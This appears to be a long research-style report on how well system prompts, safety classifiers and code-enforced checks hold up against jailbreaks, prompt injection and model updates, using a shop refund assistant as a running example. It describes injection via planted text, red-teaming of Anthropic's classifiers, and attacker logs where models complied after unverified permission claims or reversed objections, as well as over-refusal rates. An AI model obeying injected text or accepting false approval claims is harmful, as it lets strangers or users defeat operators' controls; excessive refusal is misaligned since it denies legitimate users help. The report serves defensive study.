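# Do AI safety controls outside the model's weights survive adversarial users and model updates?

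## What is a behavioural control outside the model's weights?

An external control is any rule on an AI system's behaviour that applies without a change to the model's weights. A large language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine how it responds to any input. Developers train some rules into the weights, so that a model declines, for example, to help build a weapon. Many other rules are external controls, which a company deploying the model may write into a standing instruction, give to a second model that screens messages, or program into the software around the model.

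Some users try to get around these controls, and the provider may retrain the underlying model, retire it, or adjust settings that nobody outside the company can see. How well a control keeps working under these conditions depends a good deal on where it sits in the system and what enforces it.

### The path of one request

An online shop might have a support assistant that can pay refunds. The shop's one firm rule is that a human must approve any refund of more than $100. The shop is the operator, the company that builds a product on a model. The provider is the company that makes the model and usually runs it on its own servers.

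A customer writes that a $240 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message goes first to the wrapper, the software around the model that prepares its input, checks its output and carries out its actions. One part of the wrapper, the orchestration, decides which model, tool or person handles each step.

1. The wrapper receives the message. A filter here can reject it before the main model runs at all.
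2. The orchestration sends the message to the part of the system that deals with refunds. It also settles which tools the model there can use, and that is a control too: an assistant that only answers delivery questions needs no refund tool.
3. The wrapper assembles the model's input. It places the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before the customer's message, and adds the order history and the returns policy. The system prompt can carry rules, and a filter can screen the added documents.
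4. The model processes all of this as one stretch of text and generates a response. Any trained-in rules have their effect here. The response may be a reply, or a request to use a tool: in this case, to run the refund function for $240.
5. The wrapper receives that request. No money has moved yet, since the model has only produced text asking for a payment. Program code can inspect the amount, refuse it, or hold it for a member of staff.
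6. The refund function runs, and the wrapper adds the result to the model's input. The model may then ask for another tool, and the loop starts again.
7. The model writes its final reply, which an output check can block or edit before the customer sees it.

A check at one of these points does not cover the others. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a manual for developers who build on the company's models, explains that in OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. (An agent is a model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to carry them out.) If the refund agent is in the middle of the chain, neither check covers its payment request. OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

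### Three kinds of enforcement

The most important feature of an external control is what determines whether the rule applies at the moment of use. This can be the main model, a second model or program code. The shop can write its refund rule in any of these three ways.

In the system prompt, the rule might read "Do not refund more than $100 unless a member of staff has approved it." The limit appears nowhere else in the system, so if the model requests a $240 refund, the wrapper pays it. The rule therefore depends wholly on the model following it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, describes files of standing instructions as "context rather than enforced configuration". Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says "an instruction is the wrong tool" for preventing something that absolutely must not happen, because the model will follow it most of the time but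 can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or under attack. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the security organisation OWASP's list of common weaknesses in language-model applications, also warns against using a system prompt as a security control at all. One of its examples is a bank chatbot with a $5,000 daily transaction limit in its prompt.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database can keep commands separate from data, while a language model only predicts what comes next in a run of text. That text contains both the operator's rule and the customer's request. Training can teach a model to give the operator's text priority, but this is a learned tendency, with no boundary to enforce it.

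A safety classifier applies the rule through a separate model, or through a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, is designed to stop programmers from sending sensitive data to a coding agent. A second model receives a plain-language policy file as its system prompt and the user's request as the message, and returns a decision before the request reaches the main model. The shop's policy file could read: "Block any proposed refund over $100 that has no staff approval on record." The classifier would need to receive the proposed payment as well as the chat, because a customer's message may never mention a sum. The shop would then lose the money only if the main model disobeyed the rule and the classifier also erred. But if the classifier is a general-purpose model steered by a policy file, the rule still depends on a model following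 written instructions.

As a code-enforced rule, the limit sits inside the refund function:

```
function refund(order, amount):
    if amount > 100 and not staff_approved(order, amount):
        hold for approval
    else:
        pay(order.customer, amount)
```

The model can enter any sum, but the function compares two numbers and always gives the same result for the same pair. Human approval is also this kind of enforcement because code forces the pause, although the person deciding can be careless or deceived. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that should require human approval until the operator has more confidence in the agent. OpenAI's toolkit stops the run, saves its state and resumes it only after someone approves or rejects the action. Anthropic lets operators write "hooks", code that runs before a tool call. Its *Intercept and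 control agent behavior with hooks* explains that a hook can allow the call, deny it or request a human decision, and that one denial overrides any number of approvals.

A code-enforced rule depends very little on the model's obedience, but it does depend on the programmer writing it correctly. The function above would pay three $90 refunds on the same order because it checks each payment without adding them up. It would also be worthless if the approval came from a field that the model fills in instead of the shop's staff records.

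Real systems mix these kinds of control. Code triggers some of Anthropic's hooks automatically, but a model then makes the decision, so the control is only as reliable as that decision. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) uses a different classification, dividing "guardrails", the usual word for such controls, into trained-in constraints, external models and fixed rules. That leaves no obvious place for the system prompt, which sits outside the weights but works only through them.

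### Why operators use them

Most operators have to use controls outside the weights because they reach the model through the provider's online interface and usually cannot retrain it. They can change the model's input and what they do with its output. A provider can retrain the model, but a newly trained rule takes effect only with the next version.

A prompt or a policy file takes minutes to edit. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* lists this as a key advantage of instructions over the company's ready-made filters, and reports that well-written instructions are often better than filters at producing safe output. Google Cloud gives no figures to support that claim, and it relies on the filters to stop motivated attackers. The comparison makes sense for ordinary customers, who are not trying to bypass the controls.

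Prompts are also easy to inspect. An auditor can read a system prompt in an afternoon but cannot interpret a list of weights. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) grant that prompt records help to show who changed what and when. But they object to treating the wording as proof of safety, because it documents what a developer intended rather than what the model does. They cite two cases from 2025. xAI reversed an unauthorised prompt change that had led its chatbot Grok to make false claims about a "white genocide", and OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt to make the model flatter users less. Both edits were quick, but both models needed further adjustment afterwards.

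### Two tests of persistence

A control persists under adversarial use if it still works when people try to defeat it, and under change if it still works after part of the system has changed. A control can do one without the other. The sentence in the shop's prompt might keep working through three model updates while customers are polite, then fail the first time a customer tries to get around it. A classifier might withstand months of attack and then miss everything that passes through a newly added tool.

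Both users and third parties can try to defeat a control. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a system to do what its controls forbid. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material the model reads, so that it acts for someone other than its user or operator. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV, which a recruiter's assistant then treats as an order. A customer who talks the shop's assistant into an unapproved $240 refund has jailbroken it. It is prompt injection if a stranger plants text in a product review and the assistant reads it while helping an honest customer, then sends the stranger a refund. The shop cannot prevent this by watching its customers or filtering their messages, because the planted text is in the review.

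People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently, which matters when reading published figures. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "direct" prompt injection for attacks by the user and "indirect" for attacks in which a third party alters what the model reads. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

As for change, at least five things can move under a control:

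- The weights, when the provider releases a new version or the operator picks another model. OpenAI's guide advises operators to build a prototype on the most capable model and then try smaller ones to save money, so the change is often the operator's own.
- The provider's hidden settings, such as its own instructions, its filters and its choice of which model answers. A change that the operator is not told about is a silent update. The model can even change in the middle of a session: Anthropic's hooks include one that fires when the system falls back automatically to a different model.
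- The operator's own prompt. A new line about generosity to loyal customers may weaken the line about refunds, and Anthropic warns that Claude generally follows each instruction less strictly as instructions pile up, above all when they conflict.
- The classifier, through a new version, an edited policy or a different threshold for blocking.
- The tools. If the shop adds a function that issues store credit, the check inside the refund function does not apply to it.

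The first three of these can directly affect the sentence in the prompt, but only the last can affect the check in the refund function.

### Attack success and false refusal

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. If testers try 200 times to get an unapproved refund above $100 and succeed 10 times, the rate is 5%. The rate is meaningful only if readers know how it was counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates differ in what counts as success, who or what judges it, which requests the testers start from, and whether they score each attempt or only the best of many. The last choice alone can change the rate a lot. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the rate is 2% when testers score each attempt, but 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or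 about 64%, when they score whether an attacker with 50 attempts succeeds at least once.

A system that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes, so this rate needs to be read alongside the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a control blocks. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured false refusals on safe prompts, counting partial refusals as well as full ones. It found that highly conservative defences often refused many of these prompts, while the defence that refused the fewest was also less effective at blocking unsafe ones.

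*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on an assistant for building regulations, tested defences against attacks that planted false material among the documents the assistant consults. Some defences screened out the false documents and still answered nearly every question. Others refused most questions, which lowered accuracy on honest queries by 58 to 74 percentage points. Both kinds met the thesis's target for attack success rate, which doesn't distinguish between them because it counts both refusals and correct answers as failed attacks.

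The false refusal rate is also uninformative on its own, since a control that blocks nothing has no false refusals. The numbers of honest and dishonest requests matter too. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, 50 of them fraudulent, and its classifier stops 90% of the frauds but wrongly blocks 2% of the other requests. It stops 45 frauds and blocks 199 honest customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a fraud costs and what happens to the 199. Passing them to a member of staff takes up some of their time, while ending the conversation may lose the shop their business. One way to make the choice explicit is to set the highest acceptable share of missed attacks and then let through as much honest traffic as possible, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims to do.

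Both rates describe the whole system, so they don't show whether a refusal came from the classifier or from the main model's own training. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately. They found that the classifier's share of the refusals ranged from none to nearly all, depending on what text it received, in set-ups that an ordinary table of results would describe identically. An operator who credits the classifier with the model's refusals may therefore overestimate how many will remain when the provider replaces the model.

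## Do instructions in a system prompt hold when users push against them?

A refund rule in the shop's system prompt depends on the model's learned tendency to put the operator's text ahead of the customer's. The wrapper labels each part of the input with a role, such as system, user or tool, but the labels only show where the text came from. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that the system prompt's precedence is "not directly programmed but learned", although it is often compared to privilege in computing, where the operating system blocks a user who lacks permission.

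Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, define the ranking that a model should learn in *IH-Challenge*. The provider's own instructions come first, then the operator's, then the user's, then anything a tool returns. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i. Working down the levels:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

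The shop's rule forbids every response that pays $240 without approval. No permitted response would satisfy a customer who demands the money now, so the model should ignore the demand. But when the customer writes in, no program works out which responses are permitted. During training, the model earns a reward when its response satisfies the higher-ranked instruction, and its weights shift to make such responses more likely, but other responses remain possible.

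A model trained to rank some sources of instructions above others may not follow rankings that its training didn't cover. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five levels of authority, and it is unclear whether they can handle more. An operator whose prompt says managers outrank clerks can't assume the model will apply this ranking as reliably as it ranks the operator above the user.

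Making the labels more prominent does not solve the problem either. Mu and colleagues labeled every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, with a role. This tended to help a little but sometimes made results worse, and it brought no clear improvement on the tests with the most adversarial messages.

### How well models followed real prompts

Earlier tests mostly used simple, artificial instructions, so Mu and colleagues collected prompts that people had written for real assistants. The prompts came from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, and from HuggingChat, a free chat service. On average, each prompt contained 5.1 "guardrails", which are rules concrete enough for a tester to mark as kept or broken.

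A stress test used the prompt of a pirate adventure game with between 1 and 20 added rules, each requiring a particular piece of text in response to a particular message. Each run triggered every rule in turn and counted as a pass only if the model obeyed all of them, with 100 runs for each number of rules. The pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules increased, even though nobody was attacking the models and the rules did not conflict with the user's messages.

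A run passes only if the model follows every rule, so the pass rate falls more steeply than compliance with any single rule. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, would pass a 20-rule run only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). But for the pass rate to fall to about 1%, compliance with each rule has to drop to around 80%, which is poor for a rule that nobody is contesting.

The main benchmark, RealGuardrails, uses 14 of the collected prompts. Its 239 handwritten cases include ordinary requests and requests that plainly conflict with the prompt but use no technical tricks. Another 504 "distractor" cases fill the conversation with examples of an unrelated task to draw the model away from its instructions. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the handwritten cases and 54.6% of the distractors. The reasoning model o3-mini, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, passed 83.3%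 of the handwritten cases and 81.5% of the distractors.

Mu and colleagues also tried several remedies on small open models. Better training data, including realistic prompts, raised Llama 3 8B's score on the handwritten cases from 38.9% to 46.0%. Preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses to the same message, raised it to 64.9%. Classifier-free guidance, which needs no retraining, compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference. It raised the score of a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 47.3% to 57.7%, but did little for models that had already had preference training. Asking the same model to check and edit its own response raised its score to 51.5%, but lowered its score on a collection of prompt attacks from 55.5% to 51.5%. This last remedy was the least dependable, but it is usually the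 only one available to an operator who reaches a model through the provider's interface.

### What has improved since

Guo and colleagues ran the RealGuardrails cases on GPT-5-Mini, and on GPT-5-Mini-R, a version with extra training in ranking instructions by source.

| Model | Tested by | Handwritten cases passed | Distractor cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mu and colleagues | 65.3% | 54.6% |
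| o3-mini | Mu and colleagues | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini | Guo and colleagues | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | Guo and colleagues | 89% | 95% |

Language models graded these responses, so small differences between the two studies may come from the grading, but the rise from GPT-4o is hard to explain that way.

Each exercise in the extra training pairs a rule with a short program that checks whether the response obeyed it. An attacking model writes the user's message, tries it on the model in training, and revises it using the result. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy, such as avoiding a certain word, so that the model would fail because it ranked the instructions wrongly, not because it lacked ability. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, since the model could otherwise have scored well by refusing too often. In a trial without these requests, its average score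 on tests of false refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models, offering a bounty for success and letting them revise each attempt. Training had made the ranking much harder to break, as the attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against GPT-5-Mini but 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R. Adding a second model to check the output lowered this to 7.1%. Without the output check, 1.5% of individual attempts succeeded against GPT-5-Mini and 0.4% against GPT-5-Mini-R, but the attackers averaged 33 and 52 attempts per task. When the researchers trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of GPT-5-Mini-R, its success rate started low and gradually rose, though more slowly with the output check.

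*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations from several providers. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and the open model Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. Most of the forbidden behaviours were harmless in themselves, so these scores mainly reflect how the models rank instructions rather than their general training to refuse dangerous requests.

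The wording of the system prompt made a large difference to compliance. On a shared set of scenarios, adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal, and the average fell to 85.0%, partly because responses that followed the rule but omitted the prescribed words now counted as failures. Between the second and third versions, compliance fell from 88.6% to 41.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 but rose from 70.6% to 82.0% for Qwen 3 235B. Wording tuned for one model therefore may not work with the next.

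These were single messages from fixed templates that no attacker revised, so GPT 5.4's 98.3% does not show how well it would resist someone who made 50 attempts. A good score against users also does not guarantee resistance to prompt injection. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% when the conflicting instruction came from the user but 61.2% when it came from a tool's output. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored 100% on the tool tests.

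### Long conversations

A customer can also push against instructions by prolonging the conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly providing a suicide hotline at first, but offering an answer that breaks its safeguards after many messages. This concerns rules trained into the model, but it matters for system prompts because following them is also a trained behaviour.

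Mu and colleagues had already seen a related effect with system prompts. Increasing the number of distracting examples made the task harder for their best version of Llama 3.1 8B when the examples were spread over several turns, but not when they were all in one message. The amount of text therefore doesn't fully explain the effect.

Later studies also found that compliance can weaken as conversations get longer, though the size of the drop varies. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models over 50 turns. Average accuracy dropped by 27% from the first turn to the last when the test added or replaced constraints during the conversation, while a Gemini model lost at most 12% in three of the settings. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) distinguishes recall from adherence, because a model can restate its constraints on request and still violate them. Forgetting may therefore not be the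 main cause of the drop, in which case repeating the rule in every message may not be enough to prevent it.

Unlike those two tests, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) simulated users who were trying to extract harmful material and who persisted for up to 101 turns after the model first refused. All the models became more likely to comply. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the share of safe responses to one of the two starting prompts fell from 46% at the end of the shorter conversations to 28% at the deepest point of the longer ones. The experiment does not isolate the cause, since a model that has begun to help may also be continuing the pattern of its earlier responses.

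*ADVERSA* (2026) found no such gradual erosion in the frontier models it tested. The models' responses varied early on and then settled towards refusal, perhaps because repeated pressure made the attacker's intent clearer. But this pattern comes from conversations that never ended in a jailbreak, so the sample favours the models. Erosion seems to depend on the model and the objective, and operators whose customers hold long conversations need to test at that length.

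OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges over the course of a conversation. Two months later, OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, and restored access under monitoring.

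### What attackers' own logs show

Real attackers may not need to be as inventive as laboratory ones. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026), Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, examined prompt logs from criminals and other hackers. The logs came from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had exposed the logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

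Talos found that most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied without checking. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. In one case, a model resisted helping a man build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had provided the basic functions. The man already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. In another case, a model objected that a bulk-mail scheme was close to phishing, then completely reversed its assessment after the user made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. The model also added an innocent explanation that the data contradicted. Another user switched from a model that refused to one without restrictions.

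The logs can't provide an attack success rate because they come from people who carelessly left them exposed, and Talos does not count how many requests the models refused overall. They also concern the protections of commercial tools, which combine trained refusals with whatever the provider has added, rather than the system prompts of businesses like the shop.

They do point to a weakness in the shop's rule, however. The prompt forbids a large refund "unless a member of staff has approved it", and a customer can simply say that someone has. The model could rank the operator's instruction correctly and still pay because it accepted a false claim of approval. Fixing this requires an approval record that the customer can't change, rather than better training in ranking instructions.

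### The case for a very detailed prompt

Some developers argue that system prompts perform poorly because operators write them badly. *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* (Mohan, Nambiar and Janardhan, 2026) puts 150 written controls into a system prompt, on topics including invented citations, privacy and jailbreaks. Like any system prompt, it can be used without access to the model's weights. The paper also matches individual controls to legal requirements, such as articles of the EU's AI Act, so that operators can use the text in their compliance work.

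The tests of the prompt covered three model families and 30 areas of risk. An attacking model, Claude 3 Haiku, used five strategies in five-turn conversations with the target, then wrote the best attack it had found as a single prompt. This produced 260 test prompts. Three language models from different providers judged whether each response was risky, by majority vote.

With no system prompt, 7.19% of responses were risky. A generic instruction to be safe, factual and polite barely changed this, to 7.15%, while the 150 controls reduced it to 4.55%. Mohan and colleagues describe this as a 36.8% reduction in risk. The drop is 2.64 percentage points, or about seven fewer risky responses in one pass through the 260 prompts.

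The detailed prompt also helped most with failures that can occur without an attacker. It clearly beat the generic prompt on overconfidence, fabricated citations and logical inconsistency, but the two performed similarly on jailbreaking and social engineering. The authors suggest that the models' own training already handled those cases. The controls made results worse in a few areas, including typing errors.

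Claude 3 Haiku changed its approach while developing the attacks, but the final comparison replayed fixed prompts, so no attacker studied how the 150 controls responded and tried again. One test did target the controls, by preceding them with an instruction to override them. The share of risky responses rose only slightly, to 4.83%. This is encouraging, but the test used a single prepared override and did not have a person or model search for weaknesses.

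All these figures come from the framework's own developers, who released their code and prompts so that others could repeat the test. They left a check by human judges to future work and acknowledged that the judging models may be biased towards text written in the style of the controls.

Mohan and colleagues counted risky responses, whereas the pirate-game test, where 20 rules were already too many, required a model to obey every rule. The two results are compatible because a long prompt can make a model more careful on average without making it follow any particular rule reliably.

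### What a system prompt suits

The comparison also lacks a false refusal rate, so it does not show whether the 150 controls improved the models' judgement or just made them more cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects in 13 models. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones it refuses, they calculate:

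d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is safe.

Prompts that stressed refusal made all 13 models more inclined to refuse than prompts that stressed direct answers. The average c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.302 with the first kind of prompt and 0.553 with the second. The effects on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, were smaller and less consistent. For example, with d′ fixed at 2.4, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and false refusals from 4% to about 7%. The evidence comes mainly from open models, because cost limited the tests of GPT-6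 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28–30 requests each.

A prompt is a good way to set a model's tendencies, which is what an operator wants for tone, scope and default behaviour. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models kept to permitted topics 97.1% of the time and avoided disparaging a brand 96.4% of the time. The shop can sensibly use its prompt to keep the assistant polite, confine it to orders and deliveries, and have it offer an exchange before a refund, because an occasional failure in these areas does little harm.

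A system prompt is poorly suited to rules that one determined customer could break at real expense to the operator, or that depend on a fact the model can't verify. It is also a poor place for secrets, because average compliance with rules against disclosing information was 82.0%. Compliance was lowest, at 53.2%, for a ban on using any tools, which an operator can enforce by leaving the tools out of the system. The prompt can still explain the $100 refund limit so that the assistant tells customers what to expect, but something other than the prompt has to block payments above it.

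## How well do separate safety classifiers hold?

A safety classifier has a simpler job than the main model because it only has to decide whether text breaks a rule, and developers can train and test it for that alone. But most classifiers are language models, so an attacker can search for text that they misjudge. Published results range from one serious failure in 198,000 attempts to errors on two-thirds of unfamiliar prompts.

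### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In the chemical-weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. The list needs permitted categories because without them the classifier refuses too many honest questions on the same subject.

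The developers then turn the rules into a classifier:

1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Models multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also generate new attacks.
3. The developers add harmless requests collected from contractors, so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like.
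4. They train a language model on the labelled examples until it gives each text a score for harmfulness.
5. They choose a threshold above which the system blocks. Sharma and colleagues picked the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals below fixed limits.

To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and repeat the process.

An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers, so it has to guess what the answer will contain. An output classifier checks what the model actually wrote. If it waited for the whole response, users would lose the word-by-word display they are used to, so Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to score the response after every token. Let y be 1 if the full response is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let pₜ be the classifier's estimate, after token t, that y is 1. Training minimises

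L = λ·L_next + Σₜ −[y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)]

The sum penalises wrong estimates at every position, and L_next, weighted by λ, maintains the classifier's ability to predict the next token. In use, a single score above the threshold ends the response, so training gradually shifts from the individual scores to the highest score so far.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built these classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the controls across most requests in a forbidden area. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype as a test ("red teaming") and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total.

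None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. The most successful participant matched the unguarded model's full detail on six questions across all of their reports combined.

The prototype was unusable as a product, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The much smaller increases in refusals and running costs usually quoted alongside the 3,000 hours come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. That version raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this rise was not statistically significant. The later version also added 23.7% to the cost of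 running the model and cut the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

People had not yet attacked this lower-compute kind of system at length, so Anthropic opened a public demonstration in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration.

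A week of public effort was enough to defeat a fixed classifier, although the conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a weapon could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could retrain them and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

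### Judging a response together with its request

Anthropic's further tests explained part of the weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that worked because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the response. A response's meaning can depend on what came before it. If the shop's assistant writes "Yes, the same as last time", nobody can tell from those words alone whether it has agreed to a delivery slot or an unapproved refund.

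These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. This offers some protection because a would-be weapon maker gets worse advice, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then checks it again alongside the response as the response is generated. They needed no new training method because their existing input classifier worked when given both the request and the response. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the larger classifier now had to process every response, which increased the safeguard's compute use by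 50%.

A two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though much of the reduction came from newer models and better engineering. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can be set to flag too much because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple detector that reads the numbers the main model computes internally as it processes each token. If hₜ stands for those numbers at token t, the probe calculates

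zₜ = w·hₜ + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher z means that the text looks more harmful. In training, the developers average z over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a block. They also give most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. A harmful answer often opens with harmless sentences, and this weighting avoids penalising the probe for scoring them as harmless.

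The probe costs almost nothing because the main model has already done the work. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system blocks according to a weighted average:

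z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The combination beat either part alone in tests on recorded attacks, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes. Operators who use a model through the provider's interface can't copy this design because they can't access the model's internal activity. Even the provider has to rebuild the probe for each new model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
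|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The often-quoted 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's added compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

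Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

### What the red teaming measured

The testers had eight target questions about CBRN weapons. For each question, language models listed the key information in an unguarded model's answers. A response counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well against that list as the unguarded model did. An attack was a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, and a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on all eight. In an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system,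 after 30 hours' work, and no universal jailbreak.

An attack that fully answered five questions would therefore appear in neither count. Willison objected to the similar goal of Anthropic's first contest, arguing that a partial jailbreak would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that an amateur needs reliable help with a long series of steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. This defence is reasonable for weapons that are hard to make, but it doesn't apply to harms that need only one answer, such as a leaked password or the shop's $240 refund.

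One vulnerability is also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded model, half the questions and the bounty also changed between some of the campaigns. The trend across all four systems is stronger evidence than the last figure alone.

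Results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

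The results provide little evidence about other subjects or about agents that use tools, since every target question required a written answer about weapons. It is also unclear which users receive the false refusals. Even if the rate is 0.05% across all traffic, it could be much higher among chemists and biologists. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

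A classifier also depends on the software that connects it to the model. During the bounty programme for the prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response. A larger gap came to light in August 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on contractors' exchanges with its models for 11 months.

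### Guard models that anyone can download

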